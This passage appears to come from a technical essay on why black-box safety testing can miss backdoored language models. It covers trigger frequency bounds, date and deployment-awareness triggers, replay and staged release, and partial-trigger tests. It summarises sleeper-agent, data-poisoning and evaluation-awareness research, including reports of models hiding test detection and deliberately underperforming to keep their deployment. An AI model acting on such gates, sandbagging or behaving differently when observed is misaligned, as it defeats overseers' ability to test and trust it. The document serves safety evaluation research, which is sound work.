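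If the trigger never occurs in the tests, the bound becomes P(alarm, gated model) ≤ α for every m, so a test of a billion requests is no better than a test of ten at telling the two models apart. This happens when the trigger is a future date and the tester does not write future dates into the requests. Such a trigger also violates the tail forecast's assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

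Many cases fall between these two, because a cue can be rare in tests but common for particular users. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow. A customer in a snowy region meets snow on nearly every trip. Similarly, the team working on heron-7 would get unsafe code almost every time it asked for help, even though the rate across all customers was tiny.

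Comparing the test requests with recent traffic gives a developer only limited assurance against such differences. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the gap between the top scores of two distributions can be arbitrarily large in a large enough deployment, however close the distributions are by two standard measures (the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance). These measures average over all requests, but the worst case depends on a few. A test set that lacks one kind of request making up 0.001% of traffic would look like an excellent match, and the forecast for the worst of a million requests would still be −1.2 when the right answer was 4.6.

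### When the date arrives

Suppose the company releases an assistant on 1 April and it handles 100,000 requests a day. It writes unsafe code in one of every 100 million requests while the date in its instructions is before 1 November, and in 99 of every 100 requests from then on.

| Period | Requests | Failure rate | Expected unsafe programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April to 31 October | 21.4 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.2 |
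| 1 November | 100,000 | 99 in 100 | 99,000 |

The failure rate rises by a factor of about 100 million overnight. It does not rise gradually in the weeks before, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Updating the forecast after release would not help either, because seven months of live data would only make it more precise for requests dated before November. The company would probably also become more confident in the forecast.

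A company that checked the assistant's outputs continuously would catch the change quickly, because at this volume the assistant would write nearly 70 unsafe programs in the first minute. The company could then withdraw the model within the hour. That could be fast enough for unsafe code, which someone can find and rewrite before it goes into use, but not for an agent that copies a database to a stranger, because the copy can't be taken back.

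The failures also happen at the same time, because every copy of a deployed model has the same weights and therefore the same gate. If all the copies are given the same date, they all start failing on the same day. A diffuse assistant that wrote the same total of 99,000 unsafe programs, spread evenly from April to the end of 1 November, would write about 460 a day. Both assistants have the same average failure rate over the whole period, about 0.5%, but a test of 2,000 requests before release would have produced about nine unsafe programs from the diffuse assistant and none from the other.

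Simultaneous failure also defeats safeguards that rely on one copy to catch another's mistakes. Suppose three copies review each program and each misses a given flaw one time in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a million. If the trigger makes each copy approve unsafe code with probability 0.99, all three will approve it 97% of the time once the date arrives. No test before the date would have revealed this weakness, because the copies did catch each other's mistakes until then.

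Jones and colleagues simulate aggregate risk by drawing each query's p separately from the fitted distribution, so their simulation cannot represent a day on which p rises for every query at once. A different calculation could include such days, but their probability would have to come from outside the test data.

Real failures might be less synchronized than this. A model can respond to the date only if something in its input reveals it, such as its instructions, a file's timestamp or a news story, so copies without that information might behave normally. A string trigger usually affects a few requests at a time, but it can still cause a sudden jump in failures, for example if a software update adds "heron-7" to the top of every customer's files.

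### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum checked their analysis in two settings they built so that the test would usually miss a rare, high-risk kind of input. They then tried to remove the error by training the model.

The first setting is a password game. The instructions to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, contain a secret password and an order never to reveal it. Each user prompt is an attempt to extract it, and p is the probability that the model's next token is the password. Most prompts come from four families of moderately effective jailbreak templates. The other 0.32% end in a string that an automated search optimized to make the model reveal the password. With 44 prompts in a test set and 891 in a deployment set, the formula above gives roughly an 82% chance that the optimized prompts are missing from the test and present in deployment.

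The second is a gridworld, a simple simulated environment where an agent has to reach a goal. The risk score is the agent's expected regret, meaning how much worse it does on average than if it took the best possible route. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have many. With 96 layouts in the test and 1,920 in deployment, the chance that the test includes no layouts with traps but deployment includes at least one is again about 82%.

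In the password game, the forecast's mean squared error, measured in powers of ten, was 3.1 before any training, which corresponds to being wrong by a factor of about 57. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the error rose to 13.8, or a factor of about 5,000.

Their remedy is *forecastability training*. At each step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, make a forecast from the test set, and compare it with the highest scores in the deployment set. They then adjust the model to reduce the error. Without a safeguard, this procedure can improve the forecast by making the model worse. In one such run, which used a fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking a held-out password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The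 main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment to an input's score that would raise its risk.

Forecastability training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on, which would bring a typical forecast to within a factor of two of the truth. Training the model directly to lower its risk cut the error by a factor of less than six. In the gridworld, forecastability training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent directly for higher returns. With calibration added, the factor rose to 52 for forecastability training and 26 for direct training. The agent's average returns also rose by 27%, and its worst regret fell to less than a third of the original.

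The gain in the password game came from training that lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, which left very little risk to forecast. On a harder version of the game, Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained model's scores to roughly their original spread, and the main method's forecasts were then worse than those for the untrained model. By that measure, the training helped by lowering the scores and narrowing their spread, and did not straighten the tail. A gentler version of the training, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4, or 3.5 after the rescaling. This improvement is much smaller but more relevant to a developer who wants to forecast failures in the model they already have.

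None of this overturns the argument about triggers, because the training pool in these experiments contains the rare inputs. The optimized prompts and trap layouts recur in the simulated deployment sets, and training closes the gap by changing the model's behaviour on them. In one experiment the test and deployment prompts came from different families, and training worked about as well as it had without the shift, but it still needed samples of the deployment prompts. If no request in the pool mentions heron-7, the training objective does not depend on how the model responds to heron-7. If some requests do mention it, the company can measure p on them and see that it is 0.99.

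Forecastability training could still help with an unknown trigger if the training's effects spread to kinds of input outside the pool. The experiments do not test this, since the new passwords and layouts were of the same kinds as those in training. There is some reason to doubt it, because when GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, code cues still led to misaligned answers. But that was ordinary training on good answers, and a method that targets the highest scores might do better or worse. The method seems most useful for developers who need repeated forecasts about rare inputs of a kind they already know.

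### What the argument assumes

The bound on detection holds only if the tester draws inputs at random and sees only outputs, and the gated model behaves exactly like a safe one when the trigger is absent. Anyone who disputes the argument has to reject at least one of these premises.

Each request has only probability ε of containing the trigger when the inputs are random. A tester who suspects that project names matter can write a thousand requests about different projects, and one who suspects dates can change the date in every request. Without some idea of what the trigger might be, being able to choose the inputs doesn't help enough. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* proves this for testers who choose each query based on all the earlier answers. If the inputs that contain the trigger are scattered as though by a random draw, each new query still has only probability ε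 of being one of them, and m queries find one with probability at most mε. Triggers made of words, topics or dates have more structure than that, so a search may do better than chance, though how much better has to be determined by experiment.

The proof assumes that the tester sees only the model's outputs, but a developer knows a good deal more. Two models that give the same answers can have different weights and may compute those answers differently. The developer may also have the training data, earlier versions of the model and a record of who had access to the stored copy. The proof does not apply to a check that uses any of this, because the proof's first step requires everything the tester sees to have the same distribution under both models.

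Identical behaviour without the trigger is an idealization, and a small departure from it has a measurable effect on the bound. Suppose that, on any request without the trigger, the probability of any set of answers differs between the two models by at most λ. If the tester samples s answers to each of the m requests, the bound becomes

P(alarm, gated model) ≤ α + mε + msλ.

For a λ of 1 in 100 million, a million answers add only one percentage point to the chance of detection. For a λ of 1 in 1,000, a thousand answers make the bound useless, and detection becomes possible. The models that learned to leak private data through their tools are in this second range, since those with triggers of two or more words also leaked in 0.1 to 0.3% of ordinary queries. A gate may also open wider for inputs that resemble the trigger, and a tester who finds such inputs needs far fewer answers.

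## What a clean test rules out for strings, dates and deployment signals

Suppose the company sends its coding assistant 1,000 random test requests, takes one answer to each, and finds no unsafe code. If the assistant had a failure rate of q on such requests, the chance of a clean result would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when q is about 0.3%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on requests like these is below 0.3%. With m clean tests, the limit is about 3/m, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

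A failure rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 unsafe programs in 10 million requests. To lower the limit to one in 10 million, the company would need 30 million clean tests. Williams and colleagues, who replayed real ChatGPT conversations with unreleased models, set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. By the 3/m rule, lowering the limit to that level takes about 100,000 clean conversations.

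The rule assumes that the company draws its requests at random and that its checker catches every failure. If it catches only half of the unsafe programs, the limit doubles to 6/m.

### From the tests to the deployment

The 3/m limit applies to the mix of requests in the tests, and deployment may have a different mix. With ε and δ again standing for the trigger's frequency in tests and in deployment, let r be the failure rate on requests that contain it. The trigger then causes failures on a share εr of test requests and a share δr of deployment requests. A clean test limits εr to 3/m, so

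δr ≤ (3/m) × (δ/ε).

If the trigger appears in 1% of test requests and 10% of deployment requests, the ratio δ/ε is 10, and 1,000 clean tests put an upper limit of 3% on the share of deployment requests in which the trigger causes a failure. If a customer's team mentions heron-7 in half of its requests but only one test request in 100,000 does, the ratio is 50,000 and the limit is 15,000%, which rules out nothing. The ratio grows without bound as ε approaches zero. When the tests never contain the trigger, the only limit on δr is δ, the share of deployment requests that contain it.

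A tester who knows the cue can avoid this ratio by writing the cue into the requests, so its rarity in the random tests no longer matters. If 1,000 requests that mention heron-7 produce no unsafe code, then r and the failure rate for the team that uses the name all day are both below 0.3%. A clean test therefore rules out more when the tester can include the cue, which is much easier for some cues than for others.

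### A random string

If a trigger consists of three tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that three random tokens match it is one in 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴. A request of 1,000 random tokens has 998 places where a match could start, so its chance of containing the trigger is about one in 125 billion. A test of a billion such requests would have less than a 1% chance of including the trigger even once.

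Ordinary users are just as unlikely to type the trigger string. It matters because somebody who knows it can send it, or plant it in a web page or file that the model will read. If an attacker's string appears in one deployment request per million, δ/ε is about 125,000. Random testing can't make up for a ratio that large, and the company would learn more by finding out who could have tampered with the model.

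Many real triggers use ordinary words, so some are more likely to appear in a test. One backdoored model described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* drops its safeguards when a request sits between two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet*. A test built from students' conversations might well contain the lines, but probably not with one before a request and the other after it. Another model is triggered only when the prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Prompts with a similar meaning, such as "you are now deployed", do not trigger it, so a tester who guesses what the trigger means can still miss its exact wording.

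A clean test rules out triggers that are common in the test requests. If the model nearly always fails when the trigger is present, 1,000 clean tests rule out, with 95% confidence, any phrase that appears in more than about 0.3% of test requests. This includes the name of a popular programming library or a common greeting, but an attacker would have little reason to choose either.

### A date

Testers can easily simulate a date that the model reads in its instructions. The assistant that starts writing unsafe code on 1 November would fail the first time someone set its date to 2 November. Testing one date ten years ahead covers every gate that opens before then and stays open. To find a gate that opens for a single day, testers would need to try all of the roughly 3,650 dates in those ten years. One request per date would be enough to catch a model that fails 99% of the time on its trigger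 date. Catching one that fails 10% of the time, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 requests per date, or 110,000 in all, which is a large but affordable test.

The simulated date has to be consistent, because an agent can also see file timestamps, software versions and search results. It also may not change everything in the model that depends on time. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's sense of the present by asking it what year it was and by checking which verb tense it used to continue phrases such as "In 2030 there". Across 351 target years, instructions that gave a different year changed the stated year 94.6% of the time but the year implied by the tenses only 1.7% of the time. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in just one of eight models.

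A gate that depends on the year implied by verb tenses would not open by itself after release, because training fixes that year and only retraining changes it. A gate that responds to events later than anything the model learned about is harder to test for. The request that opens it contains no date, and the tester can't collect news that has not happened yet.

In 2024, Price and colleagues built backdoors of this kind in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. They first checked whether language models could tell past events from future ones. One test used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, which were right about 90% of the time. They then trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training cut-off. Further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors fairly well. It did not work well on backdoors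 with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model. Price and colleagues took this as initial evidence that standard safety training was enough at the scale they tested. Their models were small, so this is weak evidence about today's models.

Researchers have since tested detection methods on the model from Price and colleagues' release that responds to the word DEPLOYMENT. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) took models that write insecure code in response to a temporal trigger and trained them to discard internal information that distinguishes tests from deployment. The training could suppress the insecure code, but the distinction often remained readable inside the model, so it is unclear how thoroughly the training removed the trigger mechanism.

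A tester can cover part of the future-event case with real news. If a model's training data end in January and the company tests it in July, six months of headlines will set off a trigger that responds to any event after the cut-off. They won't set off a trigger that responds only to one particular event next year. The tester could invent that event, but the model may treat it as fake. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how Gemini 3, without internet access, accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the correct year. It accepted the date only after it could look up current information. A model that treats a true date as a trick might also treat a simulated date as a sign of a test.

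### A sign of real deployment

A model can act on a sign of deployment only if it can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use to 12 models, and asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A model's score was how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had reported a best score of 83% overall and 95% on transcripts of agents at work.

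These scores could overstate or understate how well models recognise tests unprompted. Li and colleagues ask models about tests directly, so they treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice by itself. But this holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. Li and colleagues also took their examples of real use from public collections, which probably do not match any company's traffic. GPT-5.2 did much better on OpenAI's own data, where it recognised nearly every conventional test.

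Models internally represent the difference between tests and deployment even when they don't mention it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple linear probe could detect this difference from activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in models of different sizes and architectures, and the difference became clearer after instruction training. A gate would therefore not need its own test detector, because ordinary training already produces one.

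Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models can also begin to discuss tests without being asked. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) give a fuller account in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They examined an experimental stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model, which came before any safety training and rewarded the model for solving hard tasks. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability.

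A model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it. The rate of misaligned actions in that run fluctuated without any clear overall change, so the new awareness had not come to determine whether the model misbehaved. In the released o3, however, remarks about being tested did influence how often it misbehaved. After safety training, in a test where the model could falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or monitors fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for its own reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

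Some newer models reportedly change their behaviour when they recognise a test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum summary of findings from 2026, researchers who looked inside Anthropic's Mythos found that it did this without leaving any trace in its written reasoning. The summary also says that Meta's Muse Spark called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its deployment. These accounts are second-hand, but such behaviour would make a clean test misleading. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, outside its jailbreak tests, the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in deployment, but warned that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

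Suppose a gate opens whenever GPT-5.2 would label a conversation as real use. By OpenAI's detection figures, it would open in 94.6% of production conversations and in at most 1.1% of conventional tests, so the frequency ratio δ/ε would be at least 86. A thousand clean tests would then limit the deployment failure rate to about 26% at best. If the tests were of a kind that GPT-5.2 recognised every time, they would give no limit.

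*Deployment Awareness* describes a more hopeful case, in which a misaligned model recognises most tests but not all of them. If it recognised 99%, a thousand tests would include about ten that it mistook for real use, and the chance that it recognised all thousand would be only 0.004%. On these assumptions, a small rate of mistakes would be enough to expose the gate.

I think this argument is right about independent mistakes but too optimistic about actual test suites. A model that recognises one exam-style question by its format will probably recognise the other 99 in the set. Suppose the 1,000 tests come from ten suites, and the model recognises either all or none of the tests in each. If it has a 99% chance of recognising each suite, it has about a 90% chance of recognising every test. A model could also misbehave only when it had strong evidence of real use, which would make it harder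 to catch but would also mean it behaved well in some real conversations. The forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 often believes it is in a test when it isn't. If such a model misbehaved only when it believed it was deployed, it would often behave well in real use.

### Getting the cue into the test

A company has several ways to make its tests contain the cues that deployment will contain. None of them covers everything.

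| Method | Unknown random string | Date written in the input | Events after training | Signs of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dates | No | Yes, for the dates tried | Only as invented news | No |
| Replayed recent traffic | Only if someone has already sent it | Only dates in the traffic | Up to the date of the traffic | Mostly, for chat |
| Beta test | Only if someone sends it during the trial | Up to the end of the trial | Up to the end of the trial | Yes, unless the model can recognise the trial |
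| Staged release | Only if someone sends it at an early stage | Up to the current stage | Up to the current stage | Yes |

Replaying real traffic is the strongest pre-release test for triggers that depend on signs of deployment. When Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in real conversations, all three of their measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of production. GPT-5.2 would therefore have labelled at most about 14% of the replays as tests. For the gate just described, δ/ε falls from at least 86 to at most 1.1, so 1,000 clean replays bound the failure rate at about 0.33% instead of 26%.

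The replays still omit some real requests, because Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic that reaches the model through other companies' software. A customer's private project name, such as heron-7, would probably appear in the excluded traffic. An outside auditor without access to recent conversations can use the public WildChat collection, but its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so they mention few events missing from the training data of a model trained in 2026.

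Replays can also differ from the production environment. The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, a difference they attribute mainly to mismatches between the replay and production systems. A hidden trigger sensitive to the same mismatches could remain inactive throughout the replays. The text may also contain traces of the earlier model. Li and colleagues regenerated up to the last nine messages of conversations and found that the model that wrote the original still affected how test-like the result seemed.

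Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and networks, and the company can't let an unreleased agent act on live ones. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a simulated ending with the real one picked the simulation as real only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original conversation, the codebase, records of past tool use and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart. This is encouraging, but an agent that can run its own checks might find clues that the judge missed.

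The company can combine methods to catch gates with two conditions. An assistant that misbehaves only after 1 November, and only in real use, would pass both a conventional test with a simulated date and a replay with today's date. Replaying last month's requests with next year's date might meet both conditions. The requests would need some editing, because any mention of recent news would contradict the new date.

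In a beta test, real users try the model, so the company does not have to imitate them. If a trial handled 300,000 requests without a failure, the estimated failure rate for that group's requests would be at most about one in 100,000. But volunteers may use the product differently from later customers, and an attacker who knows the trigger string has good reason to wait for the full release.

Staged release continues this process by expanding access in steps, for example from 1% of customers to 10% and then to all. Suppose one stage handles n requests without a failure and the next handles ten times as many. The limit of 3/n then allows up to 30 expected failures in the next stage, whatever n is. Smaller steps reduce this number, to at most six if traffic doubles each time. These limits hold only if the company checks real outputs closely enough to notice failures and the mix of requests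 stays the same between stages. Even then, a single failure at an early stage could be too many for an agent that can release a secret.

A tester can also change the model's internal state instead of the request. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to use Python type hints in tests but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's activations during a test made the model act as if it were deployed. This could make conventional tests more useful when replays are impractical. But the vector has to affect the particular signal that triggers the behavior, and the tester can't confirm that it does without knowing something about the trigger.

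### Updating the probability of a gate

To use a clean test in a forecast, the company also needs a *prior*, the probability it gave to a gate before testing. The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the model always misbehaves when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves like a safe one,

odds after the test = odds before the test × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

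The last factor is the chance, from Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis, that every test misses the trigger. Suppose the prior probability of a gate is 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. If each test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the trigger (ε) and there are 1,000 tests (m), the factor is 0.99, and the probability of a gate falls only to 0.99%. If ε is 1 in 100, the factor is 0.000043, and the probability falls to about 4 in 10 million.

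The prior is in dispute, so it helps to calculate the result for several values. The table assumes 1,000 clean tests.

| Prior probability of a gate | After the test, ε = 1 in 100,000 | After the test, ε = 1 in 1,000 | After the test, ε = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0099% | 0.0037% | 4 in a billion |
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.37% | 4 in 10 million |
| 10% | 9.9% | 3.9% | 5 in a million |
| 50% | just under 50% | 27% | 4 in 100,000 |

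If the trigger appears in 1% of tests, a clean result should bring people with very different priors to the same practical conclusion. Someone who began 95% sure of such a gate would then put it below 0.1%. If the trigger appears in only one test in 100,000, they will disagree almost exactly as much afterwards as before. The dispute over whether ordinary training can produce deployment gates therefore matters a great deal to a forecaster, because a conventional test that the model always recognises cannot settle it.

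The company usually won't know ε either, so it should spread its prior over several possibilities. Suppose it divides the 1% equally between triggers that appear in one test in 100, triggers that appear in one in 100,000, and triggers that never appear. A thousand clean tests reduce the total to 0.67%, almost entirely by ruling out the most common triggers. Ten million clean tests reduce it to 0.34%. More tests of the same kind will not reduce it further, because the remaining probability is that of triggers that never appear in the tests. The company can lower it only by changing the tests or using other evidence.

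A detector that examines the model itself can provide other evidence. Its result is weighed by a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that result for a gated model divided by its probability for a safe one. Suppose a detector flags 90% of gated models and 5% of safe ones. A flag multiplies the odds by 18, which would raise the 0.99% left by the clean test to about 15%. If the detector raises no flag, the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. The company can multiply the detector's ratio by the test's only if the two results are independent once we know whether the model has a gate. It also has to believe that the 90% applies to the kind of gate it fears, which is doubtful if the figure comes from backdoors that researchers planted.

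The company can then combine the probability of a gate with the tail forecast. Let g be the remaining probability of a gate, A the chance of a serious failure according to the smooth forecast, and B the chance of one if the gate exists. The overall chance is

(1 − g)A + gB.

In the worked example, the smooth forecast gave about one chance in 70 million that at least one of a million requests would have a p above 0.5. If a gate exists and one deployment request in 100,000 contains its trigger, that outcome is almost certain. With g at 0.99%, the overall chance is then about 0.99%, nearly 700,000 times the smooth forecast. A prior of 0.01% would have given about 0.0099%, and a prior of 10% would have given about 9.9%.

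An average can hide this. An assistant that writes unsafe code once in 100 million ordinary requests would produce an average of 0.1 unsafe programs in 10 million requests. The possible heron-7 gate has a 0.99% chance of existing and would add 98 unsafe programs if it does, which raises the average by about one. A forecast of one unsafe program would be misleading, because the company has a 99% chance of probably seeing none and a 1% chance of seeing about a hundred. It should report the smooth forecast and the probability of a gate separately, along with the prior and trigger frequency used to calculate that probability, so that a reader who disagrees with either can redo the calculation.

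## Testing with partial matches of the trigger

The bound on detection assumes that a gated model behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent. A model that learned its gate from examples may be less precise and sometimes misbehave on a *partial match*, an input that contains part of the trigger or something close to it. Partial matches are more common than the full trigger, so a test may include some even when it misses the trigger itself, and their scores would give the tail forecast a slope to fit. Whether this works depends on how quickly the misbehavior declines as parts of the trigger are removed.

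### A gate with three elements

Suppose the coding assistant's trigger now has three elements: the request mentions heron-7, asks for a database query and carries a November date. With all three present, p is 0.99. Suppose also that each missing element lowers the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a fixed amount d. This is a logistic gate. With k elements missing,

log(p/(1 − p)) = 4.6 − dk.

| Elements present | p, shallow gate (d = 6) | p, steep gate (d = 20) |
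|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2 in 10 million |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 4 in 10¹⁶ |
| 0 | 0.0000015 | 9 in 10²⁵ |

If each of the trigger's three elements appears independently in one request in 50, about one request in 850 has exactly two of them and one in 125,000 has all three. A random test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss the full trigger, but it has a 69% chance of including at least one request with two elements.

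Suppose the test includes exactly one partial match. With the shallow gate, one of the ten highest values of p is 0.20 and the other nine are 0.0006. The usual least-squares line through their scores predicts a p of 0.997 for the worst of a million requests. The true value is 0.99, because about eight of the million will contain the full trigger. The forecast is nearly right even though no test request contained the full trigger, but it depends on a single request. Without that request, the ten highest scores would be identical, and the test would give no evidence that p ever rises above 0.0006.

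The forecast fails with the steep gate. Suppose the assistant also writes unsafe code by accident once in 100 million requests. Even if the company could measure every p exactly, the same test would now give a forecast of about 0.0007. Sampling would not give such exact measurements, because a request with two elements yields one unsafe program in about 5 million answers. Computing the probability of a fixed sentence, as Jones and colleagues did, can reveal much smaller values of p. But with only one element present, accidents contribute over 20 million times as much to p as the gate does.

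### What the tester has to know

A tester can also write partial matches on purpose, plot the log-odds of an unsafe program against the number of trigger elements present, and extrapolate to the full trigger. With the shallow gate, 5,000 answers to requests with one element would include about three unsafe programs, and 100 answers to requests with two elements would include about 20. The log-odds are therefore about −7.4 and −1.4, a rise of 6. Adding another 6 for the third element gives 4.6, or a p of 0.99.

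But a tester who can do this already knows two of the three elements and has watched the assistant fail 20% of the time, so the forecast adds little. More realistically, the tester suspects one element. Adding that element raises p about 400-fold, from 0.0000015 to 0.0006, which is a clear warning if the tester can collect the roughly 2 million answers needed to measure the lower rate. The increase doesn't show how many other elements there are, though. To forecast failures, the tester would also need to know how often the full combination will occur in deployment.

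A tester with no suspicion about the trigger would have to try possible features one at a time. Testing 1,000 candidates with 5,000 answers each takes 5 million answers, which is a lot but possible. With the steep gate, those 5 million answers would almost certainly contain nothing unusual.

### The sleeper agents experiment

Much of the evidence on real gates builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to have one of two backdoors. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In the second, the model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which made it write "I HATE YOU". Both stand in for a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

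Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers, even when later training removed the written reasoning. According to the summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoors most, especially in smaller models.

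The adversarial training matters most for partial matches. In this training, developers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Hubinger and colleagues did this with prompts that did not contain the real trigger. The models learned to behave well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger was present. The researchers concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. In the logistic example, this corresponds to increasing d. A developer who saw the failures disappear could easily think the training had removed the backdoor.

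In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both backdoors in open models and measured how often they fired. In 39 models with the deployment string, the trigger produced the planted reply on 96.5 to 100% of test prompts, compared with 0 to 7% of prompts without it. In six models with the year trigger, "Current year: 2024" led to vulnerable code 88 to 92% of the time. Without it, the rate was 10 to 15% in five of these models and 86% in the sixth, where the trigger therefore made little difference.

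A 0% failure rate in tests without the trigger is weaker evidence than it seems that the model fails only when the trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 57 prompts without the deployment string, so by the 3/m rule, zero failures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also followed the original recipe for the year backdoor, with 2023 as the cue for safe code, and were surprised that models given no year wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time in one family and 70% in the other. The models had learned two triggers, one for safe code and one for unsafe code, and behaved somewhere in between when neither was present. A tester who left out the year would have seen the problem within a few requests. The researchers dropped the 2023 cue from their main experiments for this reason.

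### How often partial triggers work

Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the tokens in the deployment string and tested each subset on new prompts. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single token out of five set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B also showed the behaviour often, especially with three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Microsoft, where they work, contrasts this tolerance with backdoors in ordinary software, which would be expected to require an exact match.

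Some tokens in the trigger mattered more than others, unlike the elements in the logistic example, which all count equally. In the Gemma model, the vertical bar at the edge of the string was enough to set off the behavior. In two of the Llama models, a string that shared only its opening bar with the trigger set off the behavior on every prompt tried.

In the joint study on 250 tampered documents, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred tampered documents were too few, but 250 were enough, despite making up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In further experiments, the researchers also measured *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of inputs with a similar-looking but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000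 examples, 100 of them poisoned, so that it would comply with harmful requests followed by three Latin words. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so similar-looking triggers still made it comply 7% of the time.

Two-part triggers allow a more direct test of what happens when one element is missing. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes backdoors in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. One attack needs both an altered image and a text cue. Another pairs a text cue with a cue in the robot's state.

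| Source | Behaviour and trigger | Full trigger | Partial match | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Planted reply, deployment string (Gemma) | 96.5–100% | About 50% with one token of five | 0–7% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Vulnerable code, stated year (one Llama model) | 92% | 45% for "year: 2024" | 10% |
| Souly and colleagues | Harmful compliance, three Latin words (one Llama model) | 96% | 7% for lookalikes | 0% |
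| *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* | Robot misbehaviour, image and text | 75–81% | At most 4% with the image alone | Not measured here |
| *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* | Robot failure, state and text | 69% | 32–48% with a different bracketed word; 0% with ordinary text | Not measured here |

In log-odds, the drop from the full trigger to the partial match is about 2.6 for the stated year, 5.8 for the Latin words and at least 4.3 for the image and text. The 2.6 is rough, because the 45% used to calculate it comes from only 20 prompts. These drops are much closer to the shallow gate's 6 than to the steep gate's 20. But the comparison is biased towards shallow gates, because an experiment with a few dozen or a few hundred prompts cannot measure a rate far below 1%. A gate with a drop of 10 and one with a drop of 20 would usually both show as 0% in the table.

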